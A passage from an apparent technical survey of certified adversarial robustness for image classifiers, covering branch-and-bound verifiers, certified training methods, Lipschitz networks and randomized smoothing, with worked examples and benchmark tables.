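Branch and bound can also serve as an incomplete verifier if stopped early, since the weakest bound among the remaining cases is always valid. The next table shows certified accuracy on 200 test images for two networks trained on adversarial examples. SDP-FO is an incomplete verifier based on semidefinite programming, a kind of relaxation that needs more computation and is also not subject to the barrier. The first four rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the next three from *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025).

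| Verifier | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% | 21.5% |
| SDP-FO | 43.4% | 32.8% |
| PRIMA | 44.5% | 38.0% |
| β-CROWN | 70.5% | 46.5% |
| GCP-CROWN with solver-generated cuts | 71.5% | 49.5% |
| BICCOS | 76.0% | 51.0% |
| Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Upper limit from attacks | 76.5% | 65.0% |

On the MNIST network, verifiers have closed almost all of the gap between the accuracy CROWN certifies and the accuracy that remains under attack. SDP-FO took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN took 21 seconds. On the CIFAR-10 network, 13.5% of the images still have neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example.

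### Clip-and-Verify and recent gains

Each new case narrows the set of possible inputs, which should also tighten the limits on hidden neurons. Recomputing these limits for every case is too slow, so most verifiers kept the ones calculated at the start. Zhou and colleagues report that a full recomputation takes 10 seconds per case for one network with three hidden layers. Their method instead reuses linear bounds that the verifier already has, which takes 0.3 seconds.

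In the example, CROWN's first pass gives y ≤ x1 + 2. This fails to prove the property for the whole square, but it does prove it wherever x1 is below 0.5. Clip-and-Verify removes that part and keeps only the box with x1 between 0.5 and 1. There, z1 and z2 range from −0.5 to 2, and the chords give

y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property without splitting. The conditions from split ReLUs can shrink the box in the same way. Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because it keeps the remaining inputs in a box even if their true region has another shape. Complete clipping uses the linear constraints directly to tighten the limits on selected hidden neurons. It adjusts one multiplier at a time on a GPU. In one test, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi stopped after ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

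A tighter bound is worthwhile only if it saves more work than it takes to compute. On a set of control problems, complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the total time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On the ACAS Xu networks, it removed 79% of the cases and cut the time from 281 to 169 seconds. Relaxed clipping removed fewer cases there but was slightly faster, at 151 seconds. On a third benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the time.

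The gains matter most on problems that verifiers could not solve before. One task was to prove that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable over a large range of starting states. α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days without clipping or with relaxed clipping, but with complete clipping it finished in about 29 hours, after examining 1.47 billion cases. On a CIFAR-100 image classification benchmark, Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS raised the number of verified properties from 121 to 131. At most 168 can be verified, because attacks found counterexamples to the rest.

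According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also includes GenBaB, which extends splitting to nonlinear functions other than the ReLU.

Das and colleagues instead saved time by reusing parts of earlier proofs. Suppose a verifier has proved that every set of values inside some box at the third layer leads to the correct label. If a later problem about the same network produces a third-layer box inside that one, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. This helps when one picture leads to many related problems, such as one for each choice of pixels that an attacker may change. Their tool, FastCert, decides whether to store such boxes and at which layers. It was 1.13 times as fast on average as the previous reuse method, and saved seven hours in total. A box that covers many problems has to allow for every ReLU that is unstable in any of them, so if the problems have different unstable ReLUs,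 the box soon becomes too loose to prove anything.

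## Training networks to be certifiable

Whether a verifier can certify a network depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same seven-layer design at ε = 2/255. The first used adversarial training, which means it learned from attacked images. It correctly labelled 88.23% of unaltered test images and 73.26% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. A branch-and-bound verifier, with up to 600 seconds per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The second network was trained for certification. It correctly labelled 81.55% of unaltered images and 70.71% under attack, and the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500 images.

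The two networks resist attacks about equally well, so they differ mostly in how easily a verifier can prove their robustness. Adversarial training improves the network's answers at the points the attack tries, but does nothing to keep the bounds tight or the ReLUs stable. Among the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified, the one trained on attacks had more than four times as many unstable ReLUs as one of the same size trained for certification. Ordinary training doesn't keep ReLUs stable either, and it usually produces networks that aren't robust.

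### The certified loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, depends only on how far the correct label leads each of the others. If mᵢ is its lead over label i, the loss is

L = log(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ)).

Ideally, training would use the highest loss anywhere in the ε-ball, but finding it is as hard as exact verification. An attack gives a value that may be too low, because it can miss the worst point. Certified training uses a value that may be too high. It computes a guaranteed lower limit on each lead over the whole ball, written m̲ᵢ, and puts these limits into the same formula:

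L_cert = log(1 + Σ e^(−m̲ᵢ)).

If every limit is positive, the network is certified at that training image. Bound propagation consists of simple arithmetic, so a training program can reduce L_cert by gradient descent, like any other loss.

The small network used throughout computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) and assigns label A when y is below 2.5, so 2.5 − y can serve as A's lead over B. At the centre of the square, the lead is 2.5 and the loss is 0.08. At the worst point in the square, y is 2, so the lead is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. Interval bounds guarantee only that y is at most 4, which gives a lead of −1.5 and a certified loss of 1.70.

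Wong and Kolter (2017) presented an early version of this method in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They applied the triangle relaxation to each ReLU and computed a bound from the dual of the resulting linear program in a single backward pass through the network. At ε = 0.1, they certified all but 5.82% of the MNIST test images for the network that Tjeng and colleagues later verified exactly. By 2026, the best method left less than 1.5% uncertified at this radius.

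Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used plain intervals instead, which give looser bounds but need much less computation. They certified about 92% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.3 and about 32% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Training was unstable at first because interval bounds on an untrained network are extremely wide. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the method needed hundreds of passes through the training data, during which ε grew slowly from zero and weight shifted from the loss on unaltered images to the certified loss. In 2021 other researchers shortened this schedule with better initial network weights and an extra penalty on wide bounds.

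### Why the loosest bounds often train best

Networks trained with interval bounds usually do better than those trained with tighter linear bounds, even though tighter bounds bring the certified loss closer to the true worst case. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to the loss function, which tighter relaxations can make discontinuous and harder to minimise.

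CROWN's bounds can be discontinuous because it sets the slope of a ReLU's lower line to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise. In the small network, u equals −l for both ReLUs, so both slopes are 1 and the lower bound on y is −2. Subtracting a tiny constant from each sum makes u slightly smaller than −l, so both slopes drop to 0 and the lower bound jumps from −2 to 0. Gradient descent makes small changes to the weights, and the gradient does not reflect such a jump. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

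Training with intervals also changes the network until the intervals fit it well. Suppose the small network has an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) + ReLU(x1 − w·x2).

The true maximum on the square is 2 for every such w, but the interval bound is 2 + 2w. Certified training therefore reduces w, although this does not make the network more robust at that point. Once w is below 0.25, intervals alone prove that y stays below 2.5. At w = 0 the bound is exact, but the network no longer uses x2. If x2 contains useful information, making the proof easier in this way reduces accuracy.

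### Mixing attacks with intervals

A separate verifier checks the network after training, so the training loss only has to produce a good network and doesn't have to be a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss. Recent methods therefore use a loss between the one an attack finds and the one interval bounds give.

SABR, from 2023, propagates intervals through a small box rather than the whole ε-ball. It runs an attack, then places a box of radius λ·ε as close to the resulting point as possible within the ball. In the small network, an attack finds a point on the edge x1 = 1, where y is 2. The interval bound over a box touching that edge is 2 + 2λ, which rises from the true maximum at λ = 0 to the full interval bound of 4 at λ = 1. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.55, compared with 1.70 for the full interval bound.

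MTL-IBP, which De Palma and others introduced in 2024, mixes the two losses directly:

L = (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_cert.

This α is the weight of the certified loss and is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. With α = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.60. Researchers call such methods expressive because adjusting one parameter moves them continuously from adversarial training to interval training.

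The best setting often gives intervals very little weight. Melis and colleagues varied this weight, α, between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Reducing α raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack across the whole range. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network made fewer mistakes, but then fell sharply as the network's bounds became too loose for the verifier.

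AD-CERT replaces the attack loss with a loss for imitating a teacher network, which is first trained on attacks. A second network then learns to give attacked images the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the originals, while the interval loss keeps it certifiable. De Palma's CC-Dist is similar, but its second network imitates the teacher's last hidden layer. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist raised average clean accuracy from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%.

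### The accuracy of certifiable networks

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. The networks trained on attacks are De Palma's, and their certified accuracy covers only the first 500 test images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On attacks (De Palma) | 88.23 / 1.2 | 78.16 / 0.0 | 47.18 / 17.4 |
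| Intervals only (Kaulen and colleagues) | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| SABR (Kaulen and colleagues) | 81.96 / 64.11 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| MTL-IBP, VNN-COMP 2026 (Ladner and colleagues) | 83.54 / 66.04 | 57.19 / 35.49 | 41.21 / 27.81 |
| MTL-IBP, wider network (Ladner and colleagues) | 85.37 / 60.28 | 57.74 / 34.60 | 41.89 / 28.35 |
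| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

Certifiable networks have lower clean accuracy than adversarially trained ones, by a few points at 2/255 and by more than 20 points at 8/255. Adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a network certifiable at 8/255 misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images, while an ordinary classifier misclassifies fewer than 5%.

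At 2/255, the verifier still partly limits certified accuracy. The wider competition network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on 14.33% of the test images for the wider network and only 6.58% for the standard one. If all these images were robust, certified accuracy would be 74.61% for the wider network and 72.62% for the standard one. At 8/255, the verifier timed out on less than 1.4% of the images for either network, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy very little.

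Small differences in the table mean little. Kaulen and colleagues trained networks repeatedly with different random seeds and found standard deviations of up to half a percentage point, which is more than AD-CERT's average improvement of 0.37 points over earlier ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. They also found that researchers had tuned some methods much better than others. Most papers report a single compromise between clean and certified accuracy, often after tuning by hand. Kaulen and colleagues instead ran 300 automated trials for each method and benchmark to find settings where neither accuracy could improve without lowering the other.

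With this tuning, older methods did much better than in their published results. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output, improved from 71.52% to 76.78% clean accuracy and from 53.97% to 59.86% certified accuracy. SABR and MTL-IBP were still clearly better at that radius, but at 8/255 all the methods performed about equally well. Plain interval training had already reached 34.97% certified accuracy at 8/255 in 2021, less than one point below AD-CERT.

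Even these figures are probably too high, because researchers commonly choose their settings based on test-set results. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main comparison, then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The combinations of clean and certified accuracy were worse for every method at 2/255 and for nearly every method at 8/255.

### What intervals can certify in theory

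Despite the lack of progress at 8/255, networks can be both accurate and certifiable with intervals, as Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019). For any continuous function on a bounded region and any desired precision, some ReLU network approximates the function to that precision, and interval propagation through this network gives nearly exact output ranges for every box of inputs. The proof cuts the function into thin slices and builds each slice from many small bumps. This construction would need an impossibly large number of neurons for images. The theorem also doesn't show that training could find such a network.

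In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), the same three researchers proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness specification for those points that intervals cannot prove. This is compatible with their earlier theorem, which lets us choose a network after the required precision is set. In the later theorem, the network is fixed first, and we then pick a specification too demanding for it, for example one with balls that almost touch. A larger network might meet that specification but would fail on a still tighter one.

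Networks with one hidden layer have a stricter limit. For some finite sets of points, no such network, however wide, can classify the points with robustness that interval analysis can prove, even when the balls around the points are a fixed distance apart.

Neither theorem explains the results at 8/255. SortNet, which has a different design, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at that radius with 54.84% clean accuracy, so the CIFAR-10 images themselves do not limit certified accuracy to 36%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. But SortNet does much worse than ReLU networks on the other two benchmarks, with 56.94% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet.

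### Networks with a built-in limit on change

SortNet is a Lipschitz network, one designed so that its outputs cannot change much faster than its inputs. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

SortNet limits change in ℓ∞ distance, but most Lipschitz networks use ℓ2 distance, for which they are the main alternative to bound propagation when a deterministic proof is required. If the list of scores has constant K in ℓ2 distance, the difference between any two scores changes at most √2·K times as fast as the input. The label therefore cannot change within a distance of

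(lead of the top label) / (√2·K).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, states this kind of guarantee for ℓp distances in general. Computing the radius requires only the network's scores. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate takes no more computation than running the network once. A new picture can therefore get its certificate along with its label, whereas a complete verifier might need several minutes to certify it.

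Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on K. In the small network, the first layer can stretch distances by a factor of up to √2, the ReLUs don't stretch them, and the final sum can add another factor of √2, so K is at most 2. At the centre, y is 2.5 below the threshold. A single output needs no factor of √2 for comparing scores, so the certified radius is 2.5/2 = 1.25. This radius is exact because the point (1.25, 0) has label B.

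In most networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is far too large a bound, because successive layers rarely stretch the same input most. Ten layers that each at most double distances give a bound of 1,024, even if no input comes close to it. Designers avoid this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing the distances between them. Each of these layers has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any chain of them.

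Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to require so much computation that most Lipschitz networks stayed small, with at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which takes only a few matrix multiplications to approximate. Once per pass through the training data, it replaces the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated error. The paper also proves that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight of 1 or −1, which means it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with a simpler step that shifts some channels by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. In place of the ReLU, it takes the absolute value of some of the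 numbers, which preserves their size, whereas a ReLU would set the negative ones to zero.

With 256 million parameters, LipNeXt reached 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A version twice as large, trained with extra synthetic images, reached 92.7% and 81.7%. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table, because an ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 contains an ℓ∞ ball of only about 0.65/255. The larger network also certified 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255. That ball contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.94/255, so the network's certified accuracy at that ℓ∞ radius is at least 55.8%. The best ReLU network in the table certifies 66.04% at almost the same ℓ∞ radius, but its clean accuracy is about nine points lower and its verifier is much slower.

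LipNeXt also works on ImageNet, a set of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, where earlier Lipschitz networks did poorly. A version with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Another version, trained for the much larger radius of 1, reached 41.0% and 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier network. In tests on 400 of the classes, widening the network kept improving both clean and certified accuracy, up to the largest size Hu and colleagues tried.

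## Randomized smoothing

The methods described so far certify a network directly, so the network must be small enough for a verifier or have a built-in limit on how much its output can change. Randomized smoothing instead certifies a new classifier built around the network. To label a picture, the new classifier runs the network on many copies of it, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. The proof depends only on how often the network gives each label, so the network can have any size or design, and its owner can keep the weights secret.

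If f is the original network, called the base classifier, then the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the label that f is most likely to give to x + noise.

The noise is an independent random number added to each input value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Smoothing does not make the base classifier more robust. The base classifier may have adversarial examples as close to x as before, so the guarantee applies only to the vote, not to a single run of the network.

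### From differential privacy to an exact radius

The first certificates of this kind came from differential privacy, a way of publishing results from a database without revealing any one person's record. Enough random noise makes every possible result almost equally likely whether or not the record changes. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. With suitable noise, a permitted change to the picture can raise or lower a label's average score by at most a factor e^a, plus a small constant b. They proved that the top label cannot change if its average score is above

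e^(2a) · (the runner-up's average score) + (1 + e^a) · b.

With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the top score must be at least about 2.7 times the runner-up's, so average scores of 0.8 and 0.2 pass but 0.7 and 0.3 do not. PixelDP was the first certified defence to work on a large ImageNet classifier.

This guarantee was loose, because a smoothed classifier is always more robust than the formula implies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact radius for Gaussian noise. Let pA be a lower limit on the probability that f gives a noisy copy the label A, and let pB be an upper limit on the probability of any other label. If pA is larger than pB, then g returns A for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

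R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The other labels together have probability at most 1 − pA, so researchers usually set pB to that value, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

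### Why the radius holds

Suppose there are only two labels and an attacker shifts the image x by δ, so the noisy copies are centred on x + δ instead of x. We know only that f assigns label A to a share pA of the copies around x. We therefore consider the worst f consistent with this, which is the one that assigns A to the smallest share of the copies around x + δ.

In the worst case, the points with label A are those that are most common around x relative to how common they are around x + δ. For Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with label A on the side nearer x and the other label beyond it. For the near side to hold a share pA of the original copies, the boundary must be σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) away from x. After the move, the share with label A is

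Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the move. The share stays above one half, and A wins the vote, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). In the example with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, a move of length 1 can reduce A's share from 99% to 63%, and a move of 1.16 can reduce it to 50%.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius, because the worst f changes its vote just beyond R. A real network may be robust beyond R, but proving this requires more information about the network.

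The small network from the first section is close to the worst case for the smoothing guarantee, a straight decision boundary, because the part of its boundary nearest to (0, 0) is the line x1 = 1.25. With σ = 0.5, about 99.36% of noisy copies of (0, 0) get label A, so the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 1.245, slightly below the original network's radius of 1.25.

Brau and colleagues connect smoothing to the Lipschitz networks of the previous section. For any f, Φ⁻¹ of a label's probability under noise changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. Dividing the top label's lead over the runner-up, measured in Φ⁻¹ of their probabilities, by 2/σ therefore gives the same formula for R. The noise limits how quickly a smoothed classifier's output can change, as the layers do in a Lipschitz network.

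### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From this count, calculate a lower limit on pA that is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius that follows from the limit. Otherwise, abstain.

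The second step needs new copies because a label chosen for being common in one sample tends to be overrepresented in that sample.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the lower limit on pA is about 0.989. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 1.145 instead of 1.16. If 990 of only 1,000 copies get the label, the limit is about 0.976 and the radius is about 0.99.

Sampling also caps the radius. If all n copies get the same label, the lower limit on pA is still only α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. The cap is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and only about 4.3σ with a million. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would be robust at any distance, but this procedure could not certify it beyond the cap.

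The result is a statistical guarantee, not a proof. Hu and colleagues, whose LipNeXt networks give deterministic certificates, argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. At α = 0.001, one could expect up to 50 false certificates among 50,000. They add that a lower α requires many more samples. But with 100,000 samples, reducing α to one in a million lowers the cap on the certified radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy is not very sensitive to α. Users can therefore make errors very rare, though not impossible, with little loss of certified radius or accuracy.

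Computing time is a bigger problem. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification almost tenfold by approximating the network near each picture with a linear function and calculating how the noise passes through it.

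Predicting a label without certifying it takes far fewer copies. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, a prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures because the vote was too close to be sure of the winner. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention by finding a change inside the certified radius that leaves A barely ahead. The theorem guarantees that the ideal classifier g still returns A, but the program that estimates g will often abstain.

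### Results on ImageNet

A smoothed classifier works well only if its base classifier can recognise very noisy pictures, and ordinary networks are rarely trained on such pictures. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on ImageNet pictures with added noise. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier reached 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. It could certify nothing at radius 1, because sampling caps the certified radius at 0.95 for this noise level. More noise raises the cap but hides more of the picture. With σ = 0.5, clean accuracy fell to 57%, and certified accuracy at radius 1 was 37%. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was only 44%.

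Another way to handle the noise is to remove it before classification. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did this with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing it gradually. They used an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier with 88.6% accuracy, without further training. For a given σ, they found the stage of the diffusion process with the same proportion of noise, then ran the model once to estimate the original picture. One step is much faster than the usual hundreds, and it also gave the classifier better pictures. Carlini and colleagues think this is because extra steps add new noise and made-up details. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%, from a previous best of 57%. However, unlike most of the earlier classifiers, this one had been trained on far more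 pictures than ImageNet contains.

In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) used the same two models but denoised each noisy copy 40 times, with ten steps each time, and took a vote among the results. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 77.8%. In their own test, the single-step method reached 74.0%, so the extra denoising accounts for only about four points at this radius. At radius 1 it added about seven.

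Newer methods have mostly reduced computing time. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to form similar internal representations of a picture at neighbouring noise levels, so that it can classify a noisy copy directly. It reached 64.0% at radius 0.5 and took 101 seconds to classify 100,000 noisy copies of a picture. They also tested the two diffusion methods with a smaller classifier that had 81.35% accuracy. The single-step method reached only 61.0% with this classifier, so much of its original result came from the stronger one. DensePure reached 64.6% with five votes of five steps each, but took more than 52 minutes to classify 10,000 copies of a picture. The full version of DensePure uses 16 times as many denoising steps.

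The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, at three ℓ2 radii. The first two rows use the figures that Carlini and colleagues collected.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (Lecuyer and colleagues) | 16.0 | – | – |
| Noise-trained network (Cohen and colleagues) | 49.0 | 37.0 | 19.0 |
| One denoising step (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 |
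| DensePure (Xiao and colleagues) | 77.8 | 67.0 | 42.2 |
| Single combined network (Lei and colleagues) | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 |

Most of these tests used only 500 or 1,000 images, so differences of two or three percentage points may be due to chance. LipNeXt certifies only 22.4% of images at radius 1, but needs just one run of the network.

DensePure still has the highest figures at radii 1 and 2 in a comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method, which doesn't use smoothing, reached 45.7% at radius 1 and took 2.7 minutes per image, while DensePure took 36 minutes in their measurements. However, the new method's radius depends on a local Lipschitz constant that they estimate but do not bound. If the estimate is too low, the certificate can be false, and no stated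 failure probability covers this error.

Diffusion models help less at large radii, which require more noise. At radius 3, Carlini and colleagues' method did worse than earlier methods that trained the classifier on noisy pictures. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes such losses to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, which leave the classifier with pictures unlike those it was trained on. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) notes that the denoiser can also produce a clean picture that no longer shows the original object. Its method trains the classifier further but leaves out such pictures, which it detects from the classifier's low confidence.

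### Small changes to every pixel

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball, but much verification work uses ℓ∞ distance. If each of d input values changes by r, the total change has ℓ2 length r · √d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d.

An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Dividing an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 by the square root of this number, about 388, gives a guaranteed ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0013, or 0.33/255. The smallest change that an ordinary image file can store is 1/255, so the ℓ∞ ball contains no other storable picture. The ℓ2 ball allows a change of 1/255 to any 16,256 of the values, about 11% of them, and so contains a great many other storable pictures.

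Covering the common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet would take an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 3.2 under the sampling cap, which is more than three times the full range from black to white, and noise that strong would leave hardly anything in the picture recognisable.

CIFAR-10 pictures have only 3,072 values, so the loss is smaller. After training their classifier further, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with 91.2% clean accuracy. The ℓ2 ball of that radius contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2.3/255. The best ReLU network in the previous section certified about the same share at 2/255 with lower clean accuracy, so smoothing is competitive there, although it used extra training data. To contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, the ℓ2 ball needs a radius of about 1.74. A smoothed classifier from 2025 certifies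 only 8.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures at radius 1.75, while networks trained with interval bounds certify about 35% at 8/255.

Several results from 2020 show that changing the kind of noise cannot help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that for a broad class of distributions that add independent noise of the same kind to every input value, the largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, the rate for Gaussian noise. Blum and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the limit to every noise distribution, provided that the certificate uses only the probability of a correct label under noise. A certificate that uses more information about f could therefore avoid the limit. One such method computes many more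 statistics of the base classifier, but it is 100 times slower. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) mentions two other responses, reducing the picture to fewer dimensions first and also sampling from a second noise distribution.

Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with noise a quarter as strong. A classifier should therefore tolerate four times as much noise in the larger image, which makes the ℓ2 radius four times as large. But √d is also four times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius, which is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, stays the same.

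With Gaussian noise, the certified ℓ2 radius doesn't have to shrink as the dimension d grows if the classifier can tolerate the same σ. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the certified radius for any continuous, symmetric noise. The bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the √d factors cancel and leave a limit of about 5σ.

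### Other noise and adjustable noise

Changing the noise does help for some other distances. For the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the individual changes, the best noise is not Gaussian. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists published methods for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 1. Two methods with Laplace noise, whose distribution has a sharper peak than a Gaussian, certified 33.2% and 38.8%, and one with uniform noise certified 59.4%. All three used base classifiers trained on noisy images. Without that training, none exceeded 13% even at radius 0.5, and guessing would be right 10% of the time. Researchers have also adapted smoothing to text by deleting or replacing words at random.

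Other methods adjust σ to each image, since a clear image can tolerate more noise than a difficult one. The simplest version, which chooses the σ that gives each image the largest radius, is unsound because the original theorem assumes that g uses the same σ everywhere. A slightly altered image might get a different σ, which could change the vote.

This problem becomes severe in high dimensions. On ImageNet, a noise vector with σ = 0.5 almost always has a length within 2 of 194, while one with σ = 0.51 has a length of about 198. The two distributions hardly overlap, so the votes under one are almost no guide to the votes under the other. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that certificates for a varying σ therefore get worse as the dimension grows.

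In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level σ for each picture and keep the certificate valid by proving that σ does not change nearby. They use two smoothed classifiers. The first chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.5 and 1, and gets a certificate for that choice. The second labels the picture using the chosen σ and gets its own certificate. Within the smaller of the two radii, neither σ nor the label can change, so the combined classifier is robust there. Each certificate fails with probability at most α/2, so the total failure probability is at most α. Sun and colleagues also wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per picture, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

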